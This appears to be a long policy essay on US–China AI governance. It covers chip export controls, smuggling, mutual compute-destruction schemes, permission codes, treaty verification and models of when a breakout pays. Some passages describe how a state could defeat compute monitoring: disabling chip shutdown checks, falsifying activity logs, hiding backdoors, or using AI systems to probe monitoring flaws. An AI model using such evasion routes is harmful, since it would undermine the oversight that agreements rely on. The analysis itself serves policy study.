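The main evidence that the controls worked is China's shortage of compute. Huawei produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Somala and Bye attribute part of its difficulty to the controls. Chinese companies have also rented chips in Malaysia and bought them from smugglers, which they would have little reason to do if they could get equally good ones at home. This suggests that the controls hurt, but it also shows how porous they were, since much of that computing power reached China's developers anyway.

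There is also a good case that the controls sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency, though they can't have started it. China launched its main state fund for chips in 2014. China Focus says self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal since 2020, and argues that the controls further convinced Chinese officials not to depend on any foreign power for critical technology. In 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose main chip, made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. The next year Beijing put 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, into a new round of the chip fund.

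China's refusals of American chips are better evidence of its aims than its spending is. If China wanted self-sufficiency only because it couldn't buy abroad, it should have welcomed the H20 and H200. Instead, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and showed little interest in the H200. Its leaders may reasonably fear that Washington would cut off the supply again once Chinese companies depended on it, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20. The price, the licence conditions and the age of the H200 could also explain the reluctance. Whatever the reason, the longer China builds its own industry, the less Washington can get by offering to relax the controls.

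A China Focus essay uses William Norris's test for when economic pressure changes another state's behaviour. The target must need the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, and must have nowhere else to buy the product. The demand must also be small enough to accept, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers vital. The essay concludes that American tariffs and export controls since Trump's first term met none of these conditions.

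That is too sweeping for AI chips, because China could not get anything as good as Nvidia's best chips elsewhere except by smuggling or renting them. The first and last conditions fail more clearly. China had rare earths that American companies needed just as badly, and Washington was in effect asking China to accept a permanent second place.

The chip controls have probably both kept China short of compute for several years and given it a stronger reason to end the shortage. They have not made China accept any limits on its own AI, but Washington has never publicly offered to lift them in return for such limits. Nobody knows how Beijing would have responded to such an offer in 2023, when it needed the chips more.

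### How smuggling can block a later deal

Chips smuggled past the controls could also stop the two governments from agreeing on a limit, even if Beijing meant to keep to it. Beijing would have to show where its chips were, which it can't do for smuggled chips it has lost track of.

Legal chip purchases leave invoices, delivery records and service contracts. Smugglers try to destroy such records, and may use shell companies and false customs papers. The final buyer has reason to hide the chips from American investigators, and perhaps from its own government now that Beijing discourages foreign chips. Chinese officials may therefore not know who has the smuggled chips.

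Suppose, with invented numbers, that American intelligence believes smugglers have brought 300,000 H100-equivalents into China. Beijing agrees to a limit, searches honestly and declares 200,000. The missing 100,000 would have more computing capacity than Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole Horinger data centre. Some might have broken or been resold abroad, the American estimate might be too high, or the missing chips might be running in a secret laboratory. Washington would have little reason to believe the declaration, because China would submit the same one if it were cheating.

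In 1991, Iraq destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present and without keeping good records. When inspectors later asked for proof, Iraq could not supply it, and the United States cited the unaccounted-for weapons in its case for invading in 2003.

Missing chips may be a manageable problem if they are a small share of the total. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of Kokotajlo's views, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. If so, Washington could tolerate some missing chips, as long as there were too few to win a race. This argument is more convincing for Plan A, under which the open projects keep growing, than for a deal that stops them. Under the MIRI draft, the owners of 100,000 hidden chips could even run them legally in 6,250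 separate clusters of 16.

Kokotajlo's advice to policymakers, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, includes "enforcing or repealing export controls". Either policy would leave better records of where the chips are than the current, partly enforced controls. Strict enforcement would reduce the number of untraceable chips in China. Repeal would let Chinese companies buy openly from suppliers who kept accounts, but it would also give China much more compute before any deal. Kokotajlo also wants governments to track the chips.

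The American rule of November 2026 is a step towards enforcement because it requires data centres abroad to record whom they serve. It does nothing about chips already smuggled into China. Those chips will matter less as they wear out and fall behind newer ones, so if smuggling stopped now, unrecorded chips would be a smaller problem for a deal signed in 2030 than for one signed next year.

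## Stopping a dangerous project without giving rivals a veto over compute

Governments that agree to limit AI may want a fast way to stop anyone who breaks the agreement. But a government that can shut down a rival's data centres to stop a violation can also threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs. A compute veto is this power to shut down or deny another state's compute, which can be used as a threat in any dispute.

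A vote in a treaty body gives a country less power than a veto over compute. If the United States held a compute veto, it could stop China's chips by refusing to cooperate. Blocking a new rule in the council that the MIRI draft would create would leave the old rules in place, and everyone's chips would keep running.

Agreed enforcement can also stop chips, but the agreement sets out beforehand which violations justify a shutdown and when it has to end. The same equipment may still let a government shut down a rival's chips for other reasons. A treaty can forbid a government to do this in a trade dispute, but no authority above the two states can make it obey.

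Aarne and Petrie see some value in a mutual veto. Under one option they discuss, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute through operating licences built into the chips. They don't expect anyone to use this power regularly, but it would be meant to give lagging states leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology. They compare it to a less explosive version of MAIM, the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described. Lagging states might insist on this leverage before signing an agreement, while leading states might refuse to sign if it is included.

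### Where a compute veto could come from

| Source | How it stops compute | How fast it works | How the target could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | The supplier stops selling chips or chipmaking machines | Over years, as old chips wear out | Stockpile, smuggle or build its own industry |
| Remote shutdown | The rival sends a command that disables the chips | Almost at once | Cut the data centre off from outside networks |
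| Permission codes | The rival stops sending codes that the chips need to keep running | When the last code expires | Forge the codes or disable the check |
| Physical control | Troops or the host government seize the site, cut its power or destroy it | Within hours or days | Defend the site |

The United States already has a slow form of veto over China's compute, because it can withhold chips and the machines that make them. But China's existing chips would run for years, so withholding new ones couldn't stop a breakout that took weeks.

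Permission codes are harder to evade than a shutdown command. A cheating state could block a command by disconnecting its data centre, but that would also cut off the codes its chips need to keep running. However, a damaged cable or a mistake by the people issuing the codes could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

Codes could also help with missing chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government that really had lost some chips could rebuild trust by showing that those chips would no longer receive operating licences. This wouldn't work for the chips already smuggled into China, because they have no licensing mechanism.

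### How MACD would work

Through MACD (mutually assured compute destruction), Plan A would have the United States and China deliberately give each other a compute veto over what they build after the deal. Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours and Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought describe the main steps:

1. Each country keeps a reserve equal to the compute it had before the deal, out of its rival's reach.
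2. Each country's new chips run only while they receive codes from the rival.
3. New data centres go up in third countries. In Kokotajlo's example, the United States builds in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds in Canada, next to the United States.
4. New chip factories and robots stay in special economic zones that the rival could also destroy.
5. If the deal collapses, either country can stop sending codes or move troops into the other's sites. The other country would probably do the same.
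6. Both countries fall back on their reserves.

Kokotajlo expects that if troops were about to capture a data centre, its staff would destroy the chips to stop the enemy from using them. So neither side would gain the other's compute.

The foreign sites are meant to make stopping a dangerous project less likely to start a war. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and Chinese missiles fired at them could start a third world war. Kokotajlo thinks that seizing data centres in Mongolia would be less dangerous, though still very frightening.

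He would use codes and foreign sites together. Codes could stop chips without bloodshed, but someone might hack them or hide a backdoor in the chips. Foreign sites are cruder but harder to fake. People he consulted disagreed about which would be harder to win support for. Some couldn't imagine the United States putting its data centres in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would never trust a technical switch.

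Kokotajlo would use MACD for more than breakouts. He also wants the new compute destroyed if the countries stop letting each other see their research or go to war over something unrelated, such as Taiwan, so that the compute can't speed up a renewed race.

### How costly should destruction be?

Kokotajlo wants MACD to prevent two things. The first is anyone doing something, such as starting an intelligence explosion, that convinces a major power it is about to be completely disempowered. The second is a major power threatening another's compute over a grievance such as a tariff. MACD is supposed to prevent both by ensuring that a country that orders the destruction of another's compute would expect a heavy loss in return, that of its own new compute.

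Most disputes would fall in between. In Kokotajlo's example, a company in China works on AI that keeps learning on the job, which could be very useful but could break existing safety techniques. American officials want the work stopped, but Chinese officials think it is fine. The United States might threaten tariffs or export controls, but it probably wouldn't destroy China's compute, and China would know that. Kokotajlo accepts that somewhat frightening work would continue under Plan A, but he expects that the more a project frightens other countries, the less likely it is to go ahead.

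A simple calculation shows how the two aims interact. Suppose a state thinks a rival's project will disempower it with probability q. The state would lose L if it were disempowered, and it would lose D if it destroyed the rival's compute, mainly because the rival would retaliate. If destroying the compute would end the danger, the state should do so only if q × L is greater than D.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if it were disempowered (L) and 10 if it acted (D). It acts when it thinks the chance of disempowerment is above 10%. It won't act over a tariff that costs it 2, because it would lose five times as much by acting, so both of Kokotajlo's aims are met.

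Once the economy depends on AI, the cost of destruction, D, might rise to 50. A threat over a tariff would then be even less believable, but the state would act against a dangerous project only if the chance of disempowerment were above 50%, so it would tolerate a 40% chance. Kokotajlo expects the cost of destruction to be significant at first and then grow, so MACD would become better at preventing extortion but worse at preventing breakouts.

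MACD can serve both purposes only if D stays within limits. If the most serious ordinary dispute is worth 5, and the two countries want each other to act once the danger reaches 20%, D must be between 5 and 20. Negotiators could try to start with D in that range, but economic growth could later move it outside.

The two countries are also unlikely to have the same D. Suppose the United States would lose 50 from destruction and China 20, because the American economy relies more on AI. China would act if its risk of disempowerment exceeded 20%, but the United States would act only if its own risk exceeded 50%. If an American project gave China a 30% chance of disempowerment, China could credibly demand that the project stop. The United States couldn't credibly make the same demand about an equally dangerous Chinese project. The country that would lose less from destruction therefore has more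 leverage, even if it is behind in AI.

A government could withhold permission codes a little at a time, but the discussion so far has treated destruction as all or nothing. China might leave one American data centre without codes for an afternoon and blame a technical fault. China would lose very little by doing this, and the United States would be unlikely to destroy China's compute in response. Delaying codes could put the same kind of pressure on the United States as China's delays in granting rare-earth licences did in 2025.

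Negotiators could make this harder by having each code cover all of a country's new chips and last for three months. But such a code can't reliably stop the two-week intelligence explosion that Davidson fears. Codes that expire daily can stop an explosion sooner, but they also give each government a chance to apply pressure every day.

### Could a state stop a breakout in time?

Davidson doubts that a state would detect cheating fast enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half finished, the cheating state could copy its weights and discoveries to another site before losing its data centres, and then begin the race to rebuild with a large lead.

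A cheating state might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for flaws in the monitoring system. Davidson proposes that AIs everywhere have safeguards against helping with this search. He admits this is tricky, because people trying to strengthen the system have to look for the same flaws.

Kokotajlo proposes that research data centres publish logs of their activity in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous project almost immediately. Monthly inspections would leave a company weeks to work unobserved. Published logs would work well against a company that takes risks openly, but less well against a state that has learned to falsify them.

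A state that detects cheating must also destroy the cheater's compute quickly. Davidson suggests that the cheater could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, prepare to disrupt its rival's armed forces, and fly in troops to defend its data centres. He proposes keeping each country's military away from its own data centres and from the countries that host them. Inspectors could easily check for bases, but transport planes could still bring troops in within a day.

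The problem gets harder when more than two powers can start an intelligence explosion. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States couldn't destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help, so it would have to rely on its main rival for its security. China and Europe could also plan an intelligence explosion together.

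Davidson worries most that a state would be able to act but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under MACD, a country can cheat without attacking anyone's compute. Its rival then has to decide whether to strike first, and the fear of retaliation deters that strike rather than the cheating.

The strike would also have to destroy much more than data centres. If the chip factories survived, the cheating state could quickly build more compute, and if the robots survived, they could build more factories. By the later years of Plan A, Davidson says, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to loosen its chip export controls, and he expects far greater pressure against carrying out MACD.

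Destroying compute might not even protect the state that ordered it. If the United States cheated, it would already have pulled ahead and could keep its weights and algorithms. China would also fall further behind, because its compute would drop from about half of the American level back to a tenth.

That drop depends on when the deal begins. Under Europe 2031's projections, a deal beginning in 2031 would leave China with a reserve about a fifth the size of America's. China would still be much worse off relative to the United States than before the strike.

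The earlier calculation assumed that destruction would end the danger. If destruction removed only half the danger, because the cheating state had saved its model weights, each threshold would double. With D at 10, a state would act only if it thought the chance that the rival's project would disempower it was above 20%. With D at 50, it wouldn't gain by acting even if it were certain of being disempowered.

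Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and says this is deliberate. He thinks countries would accept them if they were frightened enough. He imagines a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI and lets companies start an intelligence explosion after real progress on safety. Other countries aren't convinced it is safe, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead.

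He thinks even this would be much better than today's race. The world would have had several years of slower progress and open debate about safety. If other countries had thought the United States was about to conquer the world, they would have destroyed the chips.

The first point is persuasive if the slower years make AI safer. The second is weaker because, with D at 50, other countries would hold back even at a 40% chance of disempowerment. They would have too much to lose from destroying compute, so their restraint wouldn't show that the project was reasonably safe. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, and he concedes that a power to destroy compute doesn't help much if nobody sees a reason to use it.

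Davidson suggests that countries could take the decision away from people by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres as soon as they detected a violation. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. It would also conflict with the understanding Bessent described in November that people would always take part in military decisions made by AI.

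### Using MACD for something else

In the discussion of their critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, 1a3orn argues that leaders would refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy. In 1a3orn's view, the danger from AI is vague and uncertain, whereas MACD would create a definite danger as soon as leaders signed. Since experts often disagree about which AI projects are dangerous, a sensible leader might conclude that a rival was more likely to use MACD for an unrelated reason than to stop an intelligence explosion.

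1a3orn gives two examples. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would destroy their compute on a whim. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might destroy both countries' compute to dominate the United States afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose 50 from the destruction and China would lose 20. If China cares about its relative position and values each unit of American loss at half a unit of its own gain, it gains 25 from the American loss. It comes out ahead by 5 even if AI poses no danger. An American government that expected China to act on this reasoning would not agree to MACD.

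Davidson's figures are a reason for China to hesitate before choosing destruction. China's economy might suffer less than America's, but China would have only a tenth to a fifth of America's compute for the race that followed, and it would lose its new robots and chip factories. Destruction would make sense only if China expected ordinary industry to matter more than AI from then on.

Kokotajlo had already told 1a3orn that he would welcome a better structure for the deal, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. His main protection against misuse is that whoever starts the destruction would suffer losses too. That should restrain a government concerned about its own losses, but not necessarily one that mainly wants to be ahead of its rivals.

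Governments sometimes seem willing to accept such losses. In 2022 Russia cut off most of its pipeline gas to Europe during the conflict over Ukraine, although Europe was its best customer. Germany, which had bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia, found other suppliers within about a year. A country whose newest chips had all stopped working couldn't replace them that fast.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as considering MACD a big improvement on a system that lets a few powers cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. He says MACD would let one of a few powers cause a worldwide "compute winter", but that power would suffer too.

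The difference lasts only as long as both countries can retaliate. If the United States secretly removed the code check from its own chips and could defend its data centres, it could switch off China's compute and keep its own. The same preparations would help it both to break out of the agreed limits and to extort China.

### Sharing the keys among several states

One way to prevent extortion is to require several states to agree before anyone's chips stop. Suppose three powers, A, B and C, can each issue codes for A's chips:

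| Codes that A's chips need | Who can stop them | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| From all three powers | B alone or C alone | Either rival can extort concessions |
| From any two powers | B and C together | B and C can gang up on A |
| From any one power | Nobody, because A can issue its own | A can break out |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could keep running with a licence from any one of a group of major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect a small country from a hostile great power. But if the United States and China both belonged to the group, each could license its own chips and neither could shut down the other's.

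With only two powers, no arrangement like the middle row exists, because either each can stop the other or neither can. Shared keys therefore require other countries that both powers trust. For example, the United States, China and three neutral countries could each hold a key, and chips could need codes from any three of the five to run. To stop American chips, China would have to persuade two of the neutral countries to withhold their codes. It would rarely manage that in a tariff dispute, but in a real emergency the neutral countries might have only hours to decide, with both powers threatening them.

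Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves. All the major states would have to sign each new version of the rules, and each version would expire after, say, three months. If the states couldn't agree on a replacement, every chip would lock, so any one state could demand concessions in return for its signature. This threat would be especially dangerous from a state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could shut down everyone else's chips and keep using its own.

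To prevent this, a majority of the states, or even a single one, could be allowed to extend the existing rules. But a state with that power could publicly sign a stricter version while secretly extending the looser one for some of its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips prove which version they are running, or keeping each state's signing key in a device that can't approve two conflicting versions. They say the details of that device need more research.

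They also propose a baseline of computing that no state could switch off. Small clusters could run anything, and larger ones could always run models that authorities had approved as safe. If a dispute stopped only AI research, hospitals and banks could keep using their AI systems.

A baseline would make a shutdown less harmful to both the target and the state that ordered it, which would lower D in the calculation. States would be more willing to stop a dangerous project, but also to interrupt a rival's research over something trivial. Aarne and Petrie warn that a baseline would be very hard to implement in early versions of the technology. The chips would have to distinguish a model serving customers from the same model doing AI research.

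### An international operator

The two powers could also give up national control of frontier AI and put all of it in one international project, such as the proposed laboratory MAGIC. No state would then have its own frontier data centres with which to start a breakout, and no state could switch off the project's data centres on its own authority. Aarne and Petrie think security processors could help show that nobody was running a frontier project elsewhere.

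They call this a significant political demand, and the American government's rejection of global AI governance suggests they are right. They think a shared project might instead grow out of earlier arrangements for sharing models or giving states a mutual veto.

The operator of a compute facility would hold a veto over everyone's compute, so states would fight over who ran the facility and where it was located. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with its plant in France. France controlled the plant because it was on French soil, whatever the terms of the shareholders' agreement. After the 1979 revolution, Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant, and Iranian officials later used this to justify enriching uranium at home.

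A state that seized an international AI project would gain far more than it would by seizing a supply of uranium. Spreading the project over several countries would reduce this danger, but each host government would gain some control over part of it.

### No shutdown power at all

The simplest way for states to avoid a compute veto is to use chips or inspectors only to check that everyone is keeping to the agreement, without the ability to stop anyone's compute. If one state cheated, the others would find out and start racing too. They could still try sabotage, as they can today, but the agreement wouldn't make it easier.

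Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based only on verification would probably be more stable than ones with rules built into the chips. A state that had secretly learned to evade built-in rules could race ahead while its rivals were still working out how to unlock their own chips. Without built-in rules, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the cheating, so the state would gain less from it.

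In a simple model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state should cheat only if cheating would give it more than about a 74% chance of winning, provided no catastrophe occurs. The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the risk of catastrophe must be about a third to deter a state with the same chance of winning.

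The weakness is that everyone would still have plenty of unrestricted compute, so a collapse could start a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie recognise that verification alone would be dangerous if a cheating state could gain a decisive advantage before others responded. They thought the state might have to do this within hours, which didn't seem particularly plausible to them in April 2025. But Davidson estimates that it would take less than a day if Plan A collapsed in 2040.

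Whether the agreement needs a shutdown power depends on what it limits. Under Plan A, compute grows enormously, and verification alone could leave too little time to react. Davidson's alternative would ban new data centres and chip factories, so a cheating state would have much less compute to misuse and its rivals would have more time to respond. The two governments might then not need the power to shut down each other's economies.

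### What host countries would gain

If MACD put data centres in third countries, those countries would gain a compute veto too. Mongolia, for example, could cut the power to American data centres it hosted or send in its police. Kokotajlo calls this a huge concession to the hosts and expects some countries to compete for it. Mongolia has no AI industry and might otherwise have no say in how AI develops. In return for hosting the data centres, it could ask for money, part-ownership or the right to see what they were doing.

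This would give hosts a larger role than Plan A offers most countries, because they could switch off a large part of America's compute. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, countries other than the United States and China eventually become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and receive benefits, including data centres on their territory.

The sums would be very large for a small country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) projects that companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026. A twentieth of that would be about twice Mongolia's GDP, although most of it would pay for chips and other equipment made elsewhere.

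Some voters might object anyway. Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi also quotes, can't imagine Canadians allowing China to build thousands of data centres, especially if China chose Canada because it was "a soft target for the US". Zvi doesn't think this would be a particularly hard part of the plan if the economics worked. Kokotajlo says that if Canada refused, China could build elsewhere.

A host country has the least leverage before data centres are built, when other countries can still offer better terms. Once the centres are running, moving them is expensive, so the host can ask for more. In 2009 Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close an American air base that supplied the war in Afghanistan, soon after Russia promised it about $2 billion in loans and aid. The United States kept the base by raising its rent from about $17 million a year to $60 million, but had to leave in 2014.

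The great powers could spread their data centres over several hosts so that no host could demand too much. But then more governments could interfere with the data centres, and a rival would have to reach more places to destroy them.

Hosts could also undermine MACD without meaning to. Mongolia sends most of its exports to China, so in a trade dispute with the United States, China could press Mongolia to interrupt power to American data centres there, without withholding any codes or sending troops. The United States would find it hard to prove that China was responsible. The United States would have similar influence over Chinese data centres in Canada.

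The danger to host countries would be more serious. MACD places data centres abroad so that a rival can seize or destroy them without attacking a nuclear power's homeland. The fighting would take place in the host country. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf have already shown governments that hosting another country's compute can make them a target.

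## What checking compliance costs, and how long an agreement can last

Whether or not an agreement includes a power to shut down chips, each government has to check that the other is complying. The access this requires can also help a rival steal secrets or choose targets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states have so rarely agreed to limit their weapons.

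### When inspections make a deal impossible

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, a common explanation for why arms control is rare, is incomplete. A state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and inspections cost very little compared with an arms race. In their model of two states bargaining over weapons, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always reach a deal by making inspections strict enough, however much one of them stood to gain by cheating.

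In practice, inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how the base is defended. Inspections must therefore be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would do better to use what it learns to attack or arm itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that a 60% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the inspected state can safely allow access that gives a 70% chance, the two states can reach an agreement. If it can safely allow only 50%, they can't, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. This is a commitment problem, because the inspecting state can't bind itself not to use what it learns.

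The conflict is worse when the banned item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when the state keeps other secrets in the same place.

Iraq's missing weapons records were only part of its trouble with inspectors in the 1990s. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive visits. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons to hide.

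Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a ship that took years to build in an open dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since reservists and civilian factories could quickly switch to military use. Britain refused to admit inspectors because it didn't want other countries to know that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

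Better inspection methods can rescue a deal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed a ban on intermediate-range missiles, with inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept those terms either. Before signing a treaty in 1987, the two countries settled on narrower inspections at one missile factory, using a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

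### What an inspector could learn from an AI site

Observers can use satellites to spot a large data centre and estimate its power use, much as a battleship under construction could be seen from outside. It is harder to tell what the chips inside are doing, because the same chips can serve office workers or train a dangerous model, just as an interwar aircraft factory could build civilian or military planes. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma this creates for states that want to restrain a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses.

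An inspector with enough access to confirm which model a company trained might also be able to steal its weights. This risk falls mainly on the United States. Training methods are even easier to steal, though under Plan A companies would publish them anyway.

Military work is the hardest to inspect. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover it. Exempting military data centres from an agreement would let a government move banned work into them, but covering them would bring foreign inspectors close to war plans and intelligence files. They advise governments to build AI facilities away from other sensitive sites now, so that later inspections would reveal less. They expect limits on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to check even after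 five years of serious effort, because the weapons move around and armies keep their workings secret.

### What governments could check, and how soon

A government might want to confirm many things. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes among them the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a finished model and the amount of compute behind it. Harack and colleagues cover many of these, as do Baker, Kulp and colleagues in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and Scher and Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The table combines their assessments.

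| What to check | Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Could start at once | Foreigners must enter the data centre |
| Where chips are | Chips report their own location | Needs more secure chips | Owners might tamper with the chips |
| What declared chips did | Security features inside the chips | Some exist, but new ones would take years | Each side must trust the chipmaker |
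| What declared chips did | Devices that record traffic between chips | Early pilots | Nobody has proved them at full scale |
| What declared chips did | Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Research stage | Needs a separate trusted cluster to interpret the results |
| Any of these, and hidden sites | Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Available now | Depends on people's loyalty and honesty |

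The methods available soonest are also among the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, which is encouraging if both governments badly want a deal. But Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse such access. Most methods that reveal less need years of research.

Harack and colleagues describe one such method, which works somewhat like the missile sensor:

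1. As a data centre runs, its chips or network devices produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. Its owner later sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, and test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Inspectors could then add up the confirmed work. If permitted work had used nearly all of a site's chip-hours for the year, too few would remain for a banned training run. Scher and Thiergart also favour physically limiting how much data can flow out of each group of chips. The groups could still send text answers to customers, but the limit would make it hard to use them together for a large training run.

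Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce suitable network devices in as little as several months. New features inside AI chips would take several years. They would also require China to trust American chip designers and the United States to trust Huawei, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Baker and colleagues propose using six kinds of evidence, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical kinds until research advances substantially. Their proposals also cover only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of chips running for months. The MIRI draft restricts clusters of more than 16 H100s, so it would need much finer monitoring than they describe.

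*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing only how much compute went into training, or what share of a site's work was training, would not stop covert development either.

Engineers have begun to build some of this equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a method for proving that a cluster ran no undeclared work, but not for checking whether the declared work was allowed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures. These are small trials by people who want the field to grow, and a rack is far smaller than a site like Horinger.

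According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology Plan A needs for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious work, perhaps sooner. If the forecasts of fully automated AI research by 2028 are right, a deal might have to begin with human inspectors and add less intrusive methods later.

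### The compute nobody declares

Checking declared data centres doesn't help if a government has undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make AI chips. Plan A would trace existing chips using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. That would still miss about 1% of the relevant compute, or 1.5% of existing chips according to Astral Codex Ten.

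Whether that is too much depends on the limit, as with smuggled chips. Of every million H100-equivalents, 1.5% is 15,000. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 15,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, in less than a day, and could match DeepSeek-V3's training run in a little over two days. A government could therefore break a low training cap with a tiny share of the world's chips.

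Under Plan A, the hidden share of the world's compute would fall from 1.5% to about 0.015% if total compute grew 100-fold by 2033 and the hidden stock didn't grow. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project in its scenario would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth trying.

A reader of the project's announcement objected that China could gain without winning, by signing the deal to slow the United States down and treating its secret project as a bonus. This is a fair challenge to the claim that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile, though China would be slowing most of its own AI industry too, and would risk losing the deal if the United States found out. The 10% figure is also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the plan's own team disagreed about covert projects and that the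 analysis could be much better.

### How long would a pause stay worth its cost?

Even good monitoring may become inadequate as a deal goes on. Gan models a pause in AI development involving a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader alone stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Its progress slows as the gap narrows, because it has less left to learn from the leader and its own research is slow.

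Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding compute, doubling it every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year.

A follower that began cheating in month 24 would have 16 times as much compute as at the start, and its own research would go four times as fast. It would learn from the leader no faster than before, so its total progress would at first be only about 1.6 times as fast. But its own research would account for most of its progress in the last part of the catch-up, so the time it needs to catch up would fall from 12 months to 5.74. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and respond.

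Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout, using these payoffs for each country:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it breaks out and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 0.6 if it waits while the other country advances.

If the leader catches the follower cheating in time, the leader resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

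Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover cheating, in findings per month, and w the number of months available to respond. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. A shorter response time therefore needs more monitoring. Gan sets its cost to each country at 27m. Each gains 1.5 from cooperation (2.5 instead of 1.0), so neither will pay more than that. The agreement can work only if:

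27 × 0.383 / w ≤ 1.5

This requires w to be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

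At month 24 the two countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for it.

The model's standard of deterrence is low, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. A frightened government might want that chance to be no more than 10%. By the same formula, this would cost about 5.2 on the first day, over three times what cooperation is worth.

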